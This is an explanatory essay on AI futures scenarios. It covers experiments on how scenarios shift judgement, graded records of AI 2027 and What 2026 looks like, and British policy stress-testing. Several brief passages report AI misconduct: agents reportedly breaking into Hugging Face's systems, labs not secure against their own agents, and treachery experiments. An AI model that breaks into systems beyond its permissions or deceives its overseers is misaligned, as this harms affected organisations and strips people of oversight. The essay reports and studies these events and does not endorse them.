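Most of these experiments used students, but Phadnis and colleagues studied experts who were advising American transport agencies on real investments for the next 30 years, such as highways, rail lines and ports. The experts judged the proposed investments before each workshop. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. In the morning, the experts discussed their own scenario, voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it, and then judged the investments again. After lunch, they learned about the other scenarios and judged the investments a third time.

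At an ocean port, experts changed 71% of their judgements after working with a single scenario. Of the changed judgements, 47% became more favourable and 53% less favourable. The share that became more favourable was 63% for investments that were useful in the scenario, and the share that became less favourable was 69% for wasteful investments. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements.

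Seeing all the scenarios did not change the experts' average confidence at the port, which was 81% both before the workshop and at the end, even though most individual judgements had changed. But in a workshop at a federal agency, experts became more interested in keeping their options open. The share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%.

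The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had some of the same effects. The experts whose judgements changed had also voted on which investments to class as useful, so a match between their votes and their changes in judgement is less surprising. Still, the findings are a good reason to give officials more than one scenario. An official who reads only *AI 2027* will probably come to favour policies that would work in that scenario, such as tighter security at the leading American company. A set of scenarios that includes a plateau might make reversible policies look better. This benefit doesn't depend on knowing how probable each scenario is.

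### Trials with AI scenarios

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read *AI 2027*, or the British or OECD scenarios, and compared their forecasts with those of people who hadn't. Researchers have run a few trials with shorter texts.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts one of four passages to read. One was a vivid near-future scenario from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Two were warnings about technology, one each by Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Bill Joy. The last was a magazine article on AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. The survey can compare experts' responses to the four passages, but it cannot isolate the effect of telling a story because the passages also differ in their authors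 and arguments.

Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, tested whether a nearer date alarms people more. In March 2024 they gave three randomly chosen groups of Americans different estimates of when AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was far off. They didn't greatly change their expectations or demand new policies either. A short statement with a date is much less vivid than a story, so *AI 2027* could still have an effect, but the result is evidence against the idea that an early date alone frightens people into action.

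The LessWrong forum post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes another experiment with a more dramatic text, a vignette in which China is about to hand control of its systems, including its military, to an advanced AI. The reader's security advisers unanimously recommend an immediate attack, and 38% of readers authorised it. Readers also estimated the chances of future events. The post tentatively concludes that a story about conflict may make cooperation seem likelier, which Carroll's experiment would not lead one to expect. The evidence is weak, with a combined p-value of 0.040, meaning that results at least this strong would occur about 4% of the time if the vignette had no effect.

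Imagining a future doesn't always make people expect it. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), participants read personalised climate narratives containing a good future, in which society acts, and a bad one, in which it doesn't. In an exploratory analysis of 1,654 people, the narratives made the good future seem less likely and did not significantly change how likely the bad one seemed.

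*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised simulations about science funding and satellites, and found that they made distant risks feel close. In one of its two studies, the story included a fixed wait of 14 months, which helped participants imagine the consequences but also gave them a specific claim to reject. Similarly, a story that gives a month for the arrival of superintelligence may feel more real to some readers, while others may decide that the month is wrong and dismiss the whole warning.

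### Whether it is enough to resemble the future

People who write single-path scenarios can answer the arithmetic by saying that they never expected every detail to come true, only that the real future would resemble the story. This is reasonable, because a story that is almost certainly wrong in some details can still be a good guide. If 20 details are independent and each is 90% likely, the chance of getting all of them right is 12%, but the chance of getting at least 17 right is 87%. The 87% figure would be lower if each event depended on the one before, because one early mistake could undo everything after it.

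Tversky and Kahneman used a question about weight to show that resemblance and probability are different. In one group of Stanford students, 68% said it was more representative of a female Stanford student to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh more than 135. In another group, 78% said that more of these women weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125. A narrow range near the middle can be typical of a group while containing few of its members. Similarly, a single-path scenario can be typical of the futures its authors expect and still be unlikely.

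The students distinguished the two ideas when each group had to answer only one of the questions. People often confuse them when they judge probability. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Most people reasonably said that she resembled a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. But most also said that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

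A scenario's writers may therefore claim only resemblance while many readers take them to be making a claim about probability. A disclaimer might not prevent this. When Tversky and Kahneman showed students the correct argument beside the tempting one in a betting problem, 76% chose the correct one, but a similar argument was much less effective in the Linda problem. Asking for counts instead of percentages greatly reduces the error. Writers of AI scenarios could use this by asking readers to picture 100 possible futures, then stating in how many superintelligence arrives by 2030 and in how many it arrives roughly as the story describes. The second number could not be larger than the first, and readers would see both before starting the story.

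## How dated scenarios have fared against events

Several AI scenarios are now old enough to compare with what happened, and some authors have graded their own. Scenarios are harder to score than forecasts because a story has no list of claims to check and usually no probabilities.

### How to grade a story

Grading a scenario starts with extracting claims that can turn out right or wrong. In early 2025, an independent evaluator extracted 35 such claims from the 2022 to 2024 sections of *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Some were precise, such as the amount of computing power used in the largest training run of 2024, but others were vague. One claim about 2022, "The hype is building", would be true of almost any year in technology. An AI model given the same text found two valid claims that the evaluator had missed, but it also combined separate claims and assigned some to the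 wrong year.

Ideally, the grader writes down the criteria before looking at the evidence. This evaluator scored each claim from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, then multiplied the two. Wrong claims earn nothing, and correct ones earn from 2 points, if everyone already knew them, to 10, if no trend pointed to them. A 10-point claim with a 25% chance of coming true is therefore worth 2.5 points on average, more than a claim everyone knew was true.

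The scores also depend on the grader. The evaluator spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland. When OpenAI's o3-mini model graded the claims for 2022 and 2023 without web access, its correctness scores differed from the evaluator's by an average of 0.75 on the two-point scale.

Claims that depend on each other are the hardest to grade. Suppose a scenario makes 20 claims. Ten come true, one fails, and the other nine describe consequences of the failed claim. The scenario scores 50% if the grader counts those nine as wrong, and 91% if the grader excludes them as untested.

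### *What 2026 looks like*

The evaluator's scores for each year were:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The bottom row adds up the yearly figures. The evaluator instead printed totals of 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, which omit two of the 35 claims, and an average of 1.43. By either count, the result is good for a story written before ChatGPT existed, and the scores decline from year to year, as one would expect. An earlier project that used the same scale gave Isaac Asimov's predictions an average of 0.82, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average.

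Graders disagreed about individual claims. Kokotajlo had written that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024. The evaluator listed this among the most impressive predictions, whereas Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year. The evaluator also thought Kokotajlo was clearly wrong to predict that hype would fade in 2024 as chatbots gained users more slowly, but a reader replied that the prediction was exactly right.

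In 2026 Kokotajlo went through the whole story with Collier. He had correctly described how programs that predict text would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then teams of agents, and had most of the dates about right. He had called 2026 the year of the AI assistant. He had also expected safety researchers to set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery and to argue about what the results meant, as they did throughout 2025. He underestimated how many people would talk to chatbots by 2026, expecting hundreds of millions when the number is in the billions.

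His largest miss was AI propaganda. In the story, it grows so powerful that the internet splits into separate systems for different ideological groups. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but added that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, because bot farm operators don't publish their data. If nobody can measure the effect, the prediction shouldn't count as a success, even if it is true.

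He also expected a wave of new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024. Only three of the seven that opened between 2022 and 2024 seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced kind. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. Kokotajlo said a rough calculation would have shown him that companies had little reason to make assistants that play video games, because processing the images costs a lot and would bring in little revenue.

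Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical forecasts in this record held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Trend lines can help to predict next year's models, but there is no trend line for how voters will react to them. The pattern has exceptions. The forecasts about chip factories and video games were wrong even though they were not political, and Kokotajlo did foresee American restrictions on selling chips to China, although he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

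### The authors grade *AI 2027*

For *AI 2027*, the authors graded speed as well as accuracy. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, a pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the story, and a pace of 0.5 means that a month of the story's progress takes two months. The group put the overall pace at about 65% and thought most of the unquantified predictions were on schedule. Some of the specific results were:

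| | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the group combined its measures. A simple average of all 15 numerical predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, and the group considered computing power less informative than what AI could do. It therefore averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. If the seven predictions about computing power had all been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged 53%.

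AI 2027's self-grading was more lenient on METR's time horizon. It compared progress at 80% success with a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model in which AI advances at the scenario's speed, and found that progress was 1.04 times as fast. Measured against the published graph, which contained an error, progress was 0.66 times as fast. A grader should normally use the published version, because readers saw it and it could not be adjusted afterwards.

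Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, had the lowest score, 17%. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% mainly reflected things such as test scores and data centre construction. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was misleading because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

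In an invented example, forecasters estimate that uplift starts at 1.30 and predict that it will rise to 1.60. They later decide that it started at 1.05 and has reached 1.35. Uplift has risen by the predicted 0.30, but it is only 0.05 above the original starting estimate, which is 17% of the expected rise. Kokotajlo was therefore right that progress could be much faster than 17% of the predicted rate. But a quantity that starts lower and rises at the same rate reaches any given level later, so the critic was right that the scenario was behind schedule on this measure.

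### Mid-2026 and after

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. The new estimate was not directly comparable with the old one because the project had dropped some older predictions, including the SWE-bench score, where the actual result had fallen far short, and the computing-power figures for late 2025, which had mostly come true. The worst result was now for public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey the project had chosen. Readers pointed out that public concern doesn't affect how fast AI advances, so it should not have counted towards the estimate, and leaving it out would have raised the result.

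The story's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up well, but its account of the middle of the year had not. In the story, China's government recognizes the importance of AI, starts merging Chinese companies' research and makes acquiring computing power a priority. The authors saw no sign of this, and Nardo noted in December that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still competed with each other. The story was more accurate about the technical gap between China and the United States. It puts China about six months behind, and the group's assessment gives a gap of seven months in one version and four in another.

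The story's other miss was its prediction that OpenBrain would by then have protected itself against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The AI Futures Project thought OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of that standard because they were not secure against their own AI agents, although they might be closer to it if only theft of the models counted.

By late 2026, revenue was far ahead of the story, while uplift had almost caught up with it. The story has the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Uplift in the story reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026. The group's November estimate of AI's effect on Anthropic's progress was 1.7, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

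The time horizon had fallen far behind the prediction. In the run that AI had slightly outpaced in February, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was roughly one working week at 50% success, which implies an 80% horizon of just under eight hours if the ratio between the two is the same as it was for GPT-5. Reaching 120 hours would take four more doublings, or 14 months at the current rate. The predicted curve gets steeper over time, so AI could keep up with it early on and still fall behind later.

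*AI 2027* looks too cautious when judged by revenue but more than a year ahead of reality when judged by the time horizon, a disagreement that a single average would hide.

### Turning a pace into a date

The group also uses the pace to update its forecast. It treats the story as beginning in April 2025 (2025.25) and reaching the Automated Coder at the start of 2027, which is 1.75 years later. If reality moves at a fraction p of the story's speed, the new date is

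2025.25 + 1.75/p

At 75% the wait becomes 2.33 years, which gives the middle of 2027. The same method works for superintelligence, which arrives at the end of 2027 in the story:

| Pace | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The calculation assumes that whatever slowed the early steps will slow the later ones by the same proportion. The AI Futures Project did not fully believe this, because in February it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Allowing for that moved the period between coding automation and superintelligence from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

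A bigger difficulty is that the speed of progress in 2025 and 2026 is poor evidence about its speed in the story's final year. The earlier progress came mostly from people using more computing power, while progress in the final year comes mostly from AIs improving AI. The authors thought the final year's events could plausibly take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Counting from August 2027, that puts superintelligence between October 2027 and August 2032, a far wider range than the table suggests.

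The method also makes a story harder to refute, because any delay just stretches the timeline. The authors stretch it only while events remain "roughly on track", but they judge that themselves. The method does produce a date that people can check. If the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by the spring of 2028, even the pace in the 60% row will have been too fast.

### What outsiders concluded

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written in the autumn of 2025, was more generous than the scenario's own authors. It put reality about one month behind after six months, or about 83% of the scenario's pace.

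The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The success rate is 51% of all predictions, 61% of the testable ones, or 87% if the emerging ones are also excluded. The tracker also reports that most predictions about capabilities were running behind. This seems inconsistent with listing only four as behind, so many of the delayed predictions are probably classed as emerging.

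The team behind FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) contributed to the original timelines but had expected later dates than its authors did. The team found an "unnerving number of parallels" with the story and moved its median forecast for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031, though it said it could not measure how many details were right.

Some of the parallels are close. In the story, the Pentagon begins to expand its contracts with the leading AI company in early 2026, and in reality it signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. Others are looser, and a reader looking for matches in a long, detailed story will usually find some. In May 2027 of the story, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compared this with the US defence secretary's decision in February 2026 to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company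 refused to accept certain uses of its AI. A judge later blocked that decision. Both events involve suspicion of people who care about safety, but the real one was a government punishing a company rather than a company dismissing its staff.

Graders also matched the same event to different parts of the story. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws on its own. It said this skill had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The tracker matched this to Agent-2, which appears in the story in early 2027, and marked it about a year early. FutureSearch matched it to a passage about Agent-1 in late 2025, which would make it a few months late.

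Nardo and the tracker's author also disagree about the broad pattern. Nardo considers the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* roughly on track and the political ones weaker. In the tracker, predictions about security and government are coming true early, while those about capabilities are late. Nardo's only political example from *AI 2027* is China, whereas the tracker's author was impressed by events in Washington, so they may be describing different parts of the politics.

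A scenario can be more accurate than most other forecasts even if the events it predicts happen later than it said they would. When Todd compared *AI 2027* with other forecasts, he ranked it among the most accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected slower progress. In a December 2024 survey, for instance, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

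### *Situational Awareness* and Anthropic's prediction

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, also made dated predictions. A scorecard from mid-2026 graded eight of them:

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at much knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, or ahead |
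| Open-source AI fades and American companies keep a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The scorecard set out in advance what would change each verdict. The verdict on open-source AI, for example, would go from "wrong" back to "open" if free models fell more than about 18 months behind the best private ones for two generations in a row. At the time, they were three to six months behind. Some readers still thought "wrong" was too harsh, because the best models remained private and investors clearly thought this was valuable.

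Another evaluation, from March 2026, graded a prediction too soon. Aschenbrenner had predicted revenue of $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the evaluation called this his clearest miss because the highest estimate at the time was $60 billion. By July, according to figures that Todd cites, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. The March evaluation had also paid little attention to competition with China until a reader objected that the whole argument depended on it. Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis for that evaluation and much of the research for the later one, so neither was fully independent of the AI industry.

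In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described such AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, proposes a test of Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Such AI should be able to automate almost all AI research, almost all the remote work at a typical scientific company or laboratory, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction fails if AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. The analysis put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%. Anthropic never stated a probability, but its wording suggested one closer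 to 50%.

To allow an earlier check on Anthropic's date, Redwood Research estimated the milestones that would probably have to come first. AI would usually succeed at a day's engineering work inside an AI company by March 2026, at two weeks' work by June and at many months' work by September. Redwood roughly converts METR's 50% horizon to these terms by halving it, to allow for the difficulty of real work. METR's November figure of about 40 hours then becomes 20, which is past the March milestone but well short of the one for June. Redwood had expected METR's horizon to reach only 16 hours by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. Progress so far has therefore been slower than the milestones for Anthropic's date but faster than Redwood's more sceptical projection.

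The prediction is still open. AI already meets one part of Amodei's description, since it can prove theorems that mathematicians could not. In some of the AI Futures Project's November calculations, AI also takes over AI research in the first half of 2027, which would satisfy the first part of the test. It looks much less likely that AI will be able to do the vast majority of remote office jobs by then.

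### Kurzweil's longer record

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them (86%) entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI predictions, later asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions, and they judged only about half true or nearly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half false.

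The difference between 86% and about half shows how much a score can depend on who grades the predictions. The drop in accuracy from the 2009 predictions to the 2019 ones matters more for AI scenarios. Both sets came from the same book and relied on the same theory of accelerating progress, yet the fairly good results for 2009 were a poor guide to those for 2019. Neither result settles Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that AI will reach human level by 2029.

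### How much a good record proves

Authors who grade themselves choose which claims to count and how to interpret them. Publishing every claim with its verdict, as the AI Futures Project does, lets others check the result. The State of AI Report, an annual review, also publishes grades for its own forecasts. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, a score of 57% with half credit for the partial ones. By the same rule, *What 2026 looks like* scores 67%. Nobody has checked whether the two sets of claims were equally difficult, so the higher score does not show that Kokotajlo is the better forecaster.

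People also pay more attention to forecasts that succeed. If 100 people each publish a scenario with a 3% chance of looking impressive by luck, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will. Luck is less of a concern for *What 2026 looks like* than for most famous predictions, since few people wrote detailed, dated histories of AI in 2021. But the story became widely known because it did well. Co-author Scott Alexander, introducing *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, presented the earlier story as evidence of Kokotajlo's skill, calling it "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

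Someone who always predicts rapid AI progress would have beaten most experts since 2022 without knowing why AI was advancing. A forecaster shows more skill by also predicting where progress will be slow. Kokotajlo did some of this when he wrote that AI would not noticeably raise economic growth by 2026.

The main limitation is that early accuracy does little to separate rival views of what comes later. The critic on Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect slower, messier change make much the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Suppose a reader gives the explosion view a 20% chance. If events up to 2026 were 80% likely on that view and 60% likely on the slower one, the reader should now give it

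(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 25%

Kokotajlo accepts part of this. He told Collier that the amount his first story should change people's minds was "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead, but it involves more changes in technology, including AIs that learn continuously, entirely new designs and the intelligence explosion. The record of *What 2026 looks like* does not test his judgement about any of these.

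Replying to Second Thoughts, Lifland expected useful evidence to appear before AI becomes that advanced, but he worried that people would not change their minds because none of it would be conclusive. Uplift is the best example of such evidence, since the two views disagree about what happens as AI takes over more of the research. If AI keeps raising the overall speed of progress through 2027, that would support the later chapters of *AI 2027* far more than correct predictions about revenue or chatbots would. If AI does most of the research but progress hardly speeds up, the case for an explosion would be much weaker, no matter how accurate the earlier chapters were.

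## How governments and others use the scenarios

A government that opens a retraining scheme in 2028 has to design it for a job market that does not exist yet. Scenarios can help even if none of them comes true, as long as one describes conditions under which the scheme would fail and officials notice in time to change it.

The standard exercise for testing policies against scenarios is a policy stress test. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* describes how officials split into groups, each of which imagines living in one scenario. The group then labels each policy robust, redundant or in need of modification, and it may not alter the scenario to make a policy work better. The groups then compare their labels in a table. Policies that work in every scenario can go ahead, and those that work in none need revising. If a policy works only in some, officials can modify it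 or keep it as a contingency plan.

### A retraining scheme in three futures

Suppose the British government plans a one-year course that would teach 50,000 displaced office workers a year to supervise and audit AI systems. The scheme is invented, but the conditions in this table come from three of the scenarios that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026:

| | Slow Burn | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
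|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses office work | Mainly junior staff, in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy | People in routine jobs that AI does well | Large numbers of remote-capable staff, suddenly, from 2029 |
| New jobs | A few in integrating and auditing AI | Many in the AI sector and in overseeing AI | Mostly jobs that need manual skill, physical presence or human contact |
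| What happens to displaced workers | Many take large pay cuts | Unemployment stays stable | Only half find new work |
| Verdict on the course | Modify: far too large | Robust | Modify: wrong skills |

In Slow Burn, graduates of the retraining course would outnumber the vacancies. In Transformation Economy, people still oversee teams of AI agents but overrule them less and less, so employers need few supervisors. Retraining can't create jobs, and half of the displaced workers in that scenario would need an income more than a certificate. Income-tax revenue falls and welfare spending rises, so the Treasury would be looking for savings just as demand for places on the course peaked.

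The test suggests that the government could instead start with a small scheme that teaches care work and construction as well as AI oversight. It could also sign contracts that let colleges quickly add places in whichever subject employers want, and plan income support for people who finish a course but find no job.

### What makes a policy robust

A robust policy does tolerably well in every future, though it may not be the best choice in any of them. One way to compare policies is by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available choice in a given scenario. The figures below are invented net benefits in millions of pounds:

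| Option | Slow Burn | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI-skills scheme | −200 | 500 | −100 | 500 |
| Large care and construction scheme | −150 | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Small scheme | 20 | 100 | 20 | 400 |
| Adjustable scheme | 0 | 400 | 300 | 100 |

The adjustable scheme is not the best in any scenario, because flexible contracts cost money, but it is never more than £100 million behind the best one. Each of the other schemes is at least £400 million behind in at least one scenario.

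Probabilities still matter, but they can be much rougher. If the other two scenarios are equally likely, the large AI-skills scheme has a higher expected benefit than the adjustable one only when the chance of Augmented Growth is above 75%. An official can be confident that the chance is below 75% without knowing whether it is 30% or 50%.

Real workshops rarely produce figures like these. The Government Office for Science's worksheet for the exercise, *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), allows an hour for testing policies and half an hour for discussing the results. The toolkit describes a single workshop as "rough and ready" and says a complex policy may need several. It also warns about groupthink and officials becoming defensive over their favourite options. New Zealand's DPMC, the department that supports its prime minister and cabinet, similarly warns of confirmation bias.

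Another problem is that different groups judge a policy in Slow Burn and in Transformation Economy, so one group may apply a stricter standard of "robust" than the other. Experts who study a single scenario also come to prefer investments that suit it, as the American transport workshops showed. Rotating the groups through the scenarios would take longer but would address both problems.

The British office also recommends testing plans against sudden shocks. Its high-adoption scenarios assume that Britain keeps its access to foreign AI models. If Britain lost that access partway through the Transformation Economy scenario, firms that had dismissed their accountants would want them back, and a scheme that had retrained them all as carers would look much less sensible.

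### Choosing an early-warning indicator

An adjustable policy is useful only if somebody knows when to adjust it. DPMC advises working out which outside events should trigger a policy change, how to monitor for them and what the change should be. The British office tells officials to ask what they would need to measure, but lets them choose the measures.

AI capability is a poor indicator for this scheme because it is the same in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so measuring it would not help an official tell them apart. Unemployment differs greatly between the two, but by the time it reached recession levels, the colleges would be a year late.

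Pay in office jobs looks like a better indicator, because it rises in Augmented Growth and comes under pressure in Transformation Economy. But average pay can rise even when nobody gets a raise, if the lowest-paid people drop out of the figures. This could happen in Transformation Economy, where entry-level recruitment collapses while demand for experienced experts holds up. It would be safer to follow the same people over time and record what those who lose office jobs are earning six months later.

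How much such a measure tells an official depends on how differently it would behave in the two futures. Suppose the official thinks them equally likely, and judges that a sharp fall in these earnings has a 70% chance of happening in Transformation Economy and a 10% chance in Augmented Growth. Seeing the fall raises the probability of Transformation Economy to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 87.5%

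If AI completes a month-long project, which is about equally likely in both, the probability stays at 50%.

Earnings six months after a job loss are still a late signal, so the scheme also needs an earlier one. In the Transformation Economy scenario, an AI replacement costs far less than a human worker, whereas in Augmented Growth a shortage of computing power forces firms to ration their use of AI. The cost of using AI for a job, relative to the salary, should therefore change before layoffs begin. Officials could write courses and recruit teachers when that cost falls sharply, and open the places when displaced workers' earnings fall. They should write down both thresholds beforehand, since a bad figure is easy to explain away afterwards.

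### Who has used the scenarios

The Government Office for Science reports that departments have widely used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies and that the set is in regular demand. It gives only one detailed example, the health department, which adapted the newer set.

The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, then reinterpreted four of the remaining uncertainties for health and social care. "Adoption", for instance, now included whether Britain would build its own capability or become locked in to a supplier's platform. Officials extended three scenarios to make them more extreme, then examined what each would mean for patients, staff and equity. They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector, sorted the anonymised transcripts by theme, and used the results to refine the scenarios.

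That work produced better scenarios, but the published account doesn't include any policy that the department started, dropped or changed as a result. In the toolkit's own example of stress-testing, officials at the environment department and the Environment Agency tested their monitoring networks against four scenarios about wireless technology. This helped them explore ways to make monitoring more resilient, but the account doesn't include any resulting decisions.

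The OECD similarly states that its paper, by Hobbs and colleagues, "contributed empirical foresight" to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio. This shows that other experts found the paper useful, but also that the group of people involved is small. Bengio was one of the nine specialists whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed, and the British office cites both documents in its own scenarios. If an official finds that all three agree, some of that agreement may come from the same few people.

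The AI Futures Project has reached legislators more directly. On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue" AI. The subcommittee held the hearing because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In his five-minute talk (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he put the chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He told the senators that humans would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs' own explanations of what was going on.

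Kokotajlo recommended far more transparency and complained that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on the premises. He also recommended moving computing power away from AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each devote about half of their computing power to this research. Reducing that share to 10%, the figure Kokotajlo gave as an example, would cut research computing to a fifth of its current level and leave 1.8 times as much for everything else. This would delay progress more than stop it. If the companies' total computing power tripled every year, 10% of it would match the amount they now use for research after about 18 months.

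Kokotajlo did not mention *AI 2027* or *AI 2040* in the talk, although readers of either would recognize what he described. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, used the hearing to promote a different remedy, a forthcoming bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. The senators were reacting to a real break-in two months earlier, and it would be hard to show that a scenario had influenced any of them.

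There is good evidence that people use scenarios, but very little that scenarios improve their decisions. Most claims about the use of scenarios come from the bodies that publish them. A government could find out more at little expense. Each policy team would write down its plan and budget before a scenario workshop, then record afterwards what it changed and why. A few years later, someone who had not taken part would judge whether the changes had helped. If 20 teams wanted a workshop, the government could randomly choose ten to go first and see how much the other ten revised their plans while they waited.

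### *AI 2040*, a plan told as a story

In stress-testing, officials start with a policy and examine how it would fare. The British office also recommends backcasting, in which officials choose the future they want and work backward to the steps they would need to take now. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, applies the same approach to the whole world.

Under the plan, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement depends on verification, and supplements to the plan explain how to check compliance and detect covert AI projects. Governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production. In the AI Futures Project's summary, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the world deliberately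 enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase adapted from nuclear doctrine.

Even under this "delay," with the limits in force, the group's economic model has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, which is 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months. The 200-fold figure comes from a footnote that a reader quoted and corrected for an obvious slip.

In its launch post, the AI Futures Project explained that "the whole point" of telling a plan as a story was to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia. This helps because a policy paper can recommend a treaty in one line, whereas a story has to show how the two governments come to sign it, how cheating is caught and how public support lasts for ten years.

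The form has a drawback, which a consultant to the project described in a critique published alongside the launch. The group had paid for the critique and asked for it to appear. The consultant's main complaint was that *AI 2040* is an optimistic forecast, rather than a plain forecast or a recommendation, and that its optimism is selective. The story includes some events because the authors want them and others because they think them unavoidable, and readers can't tell which is which.

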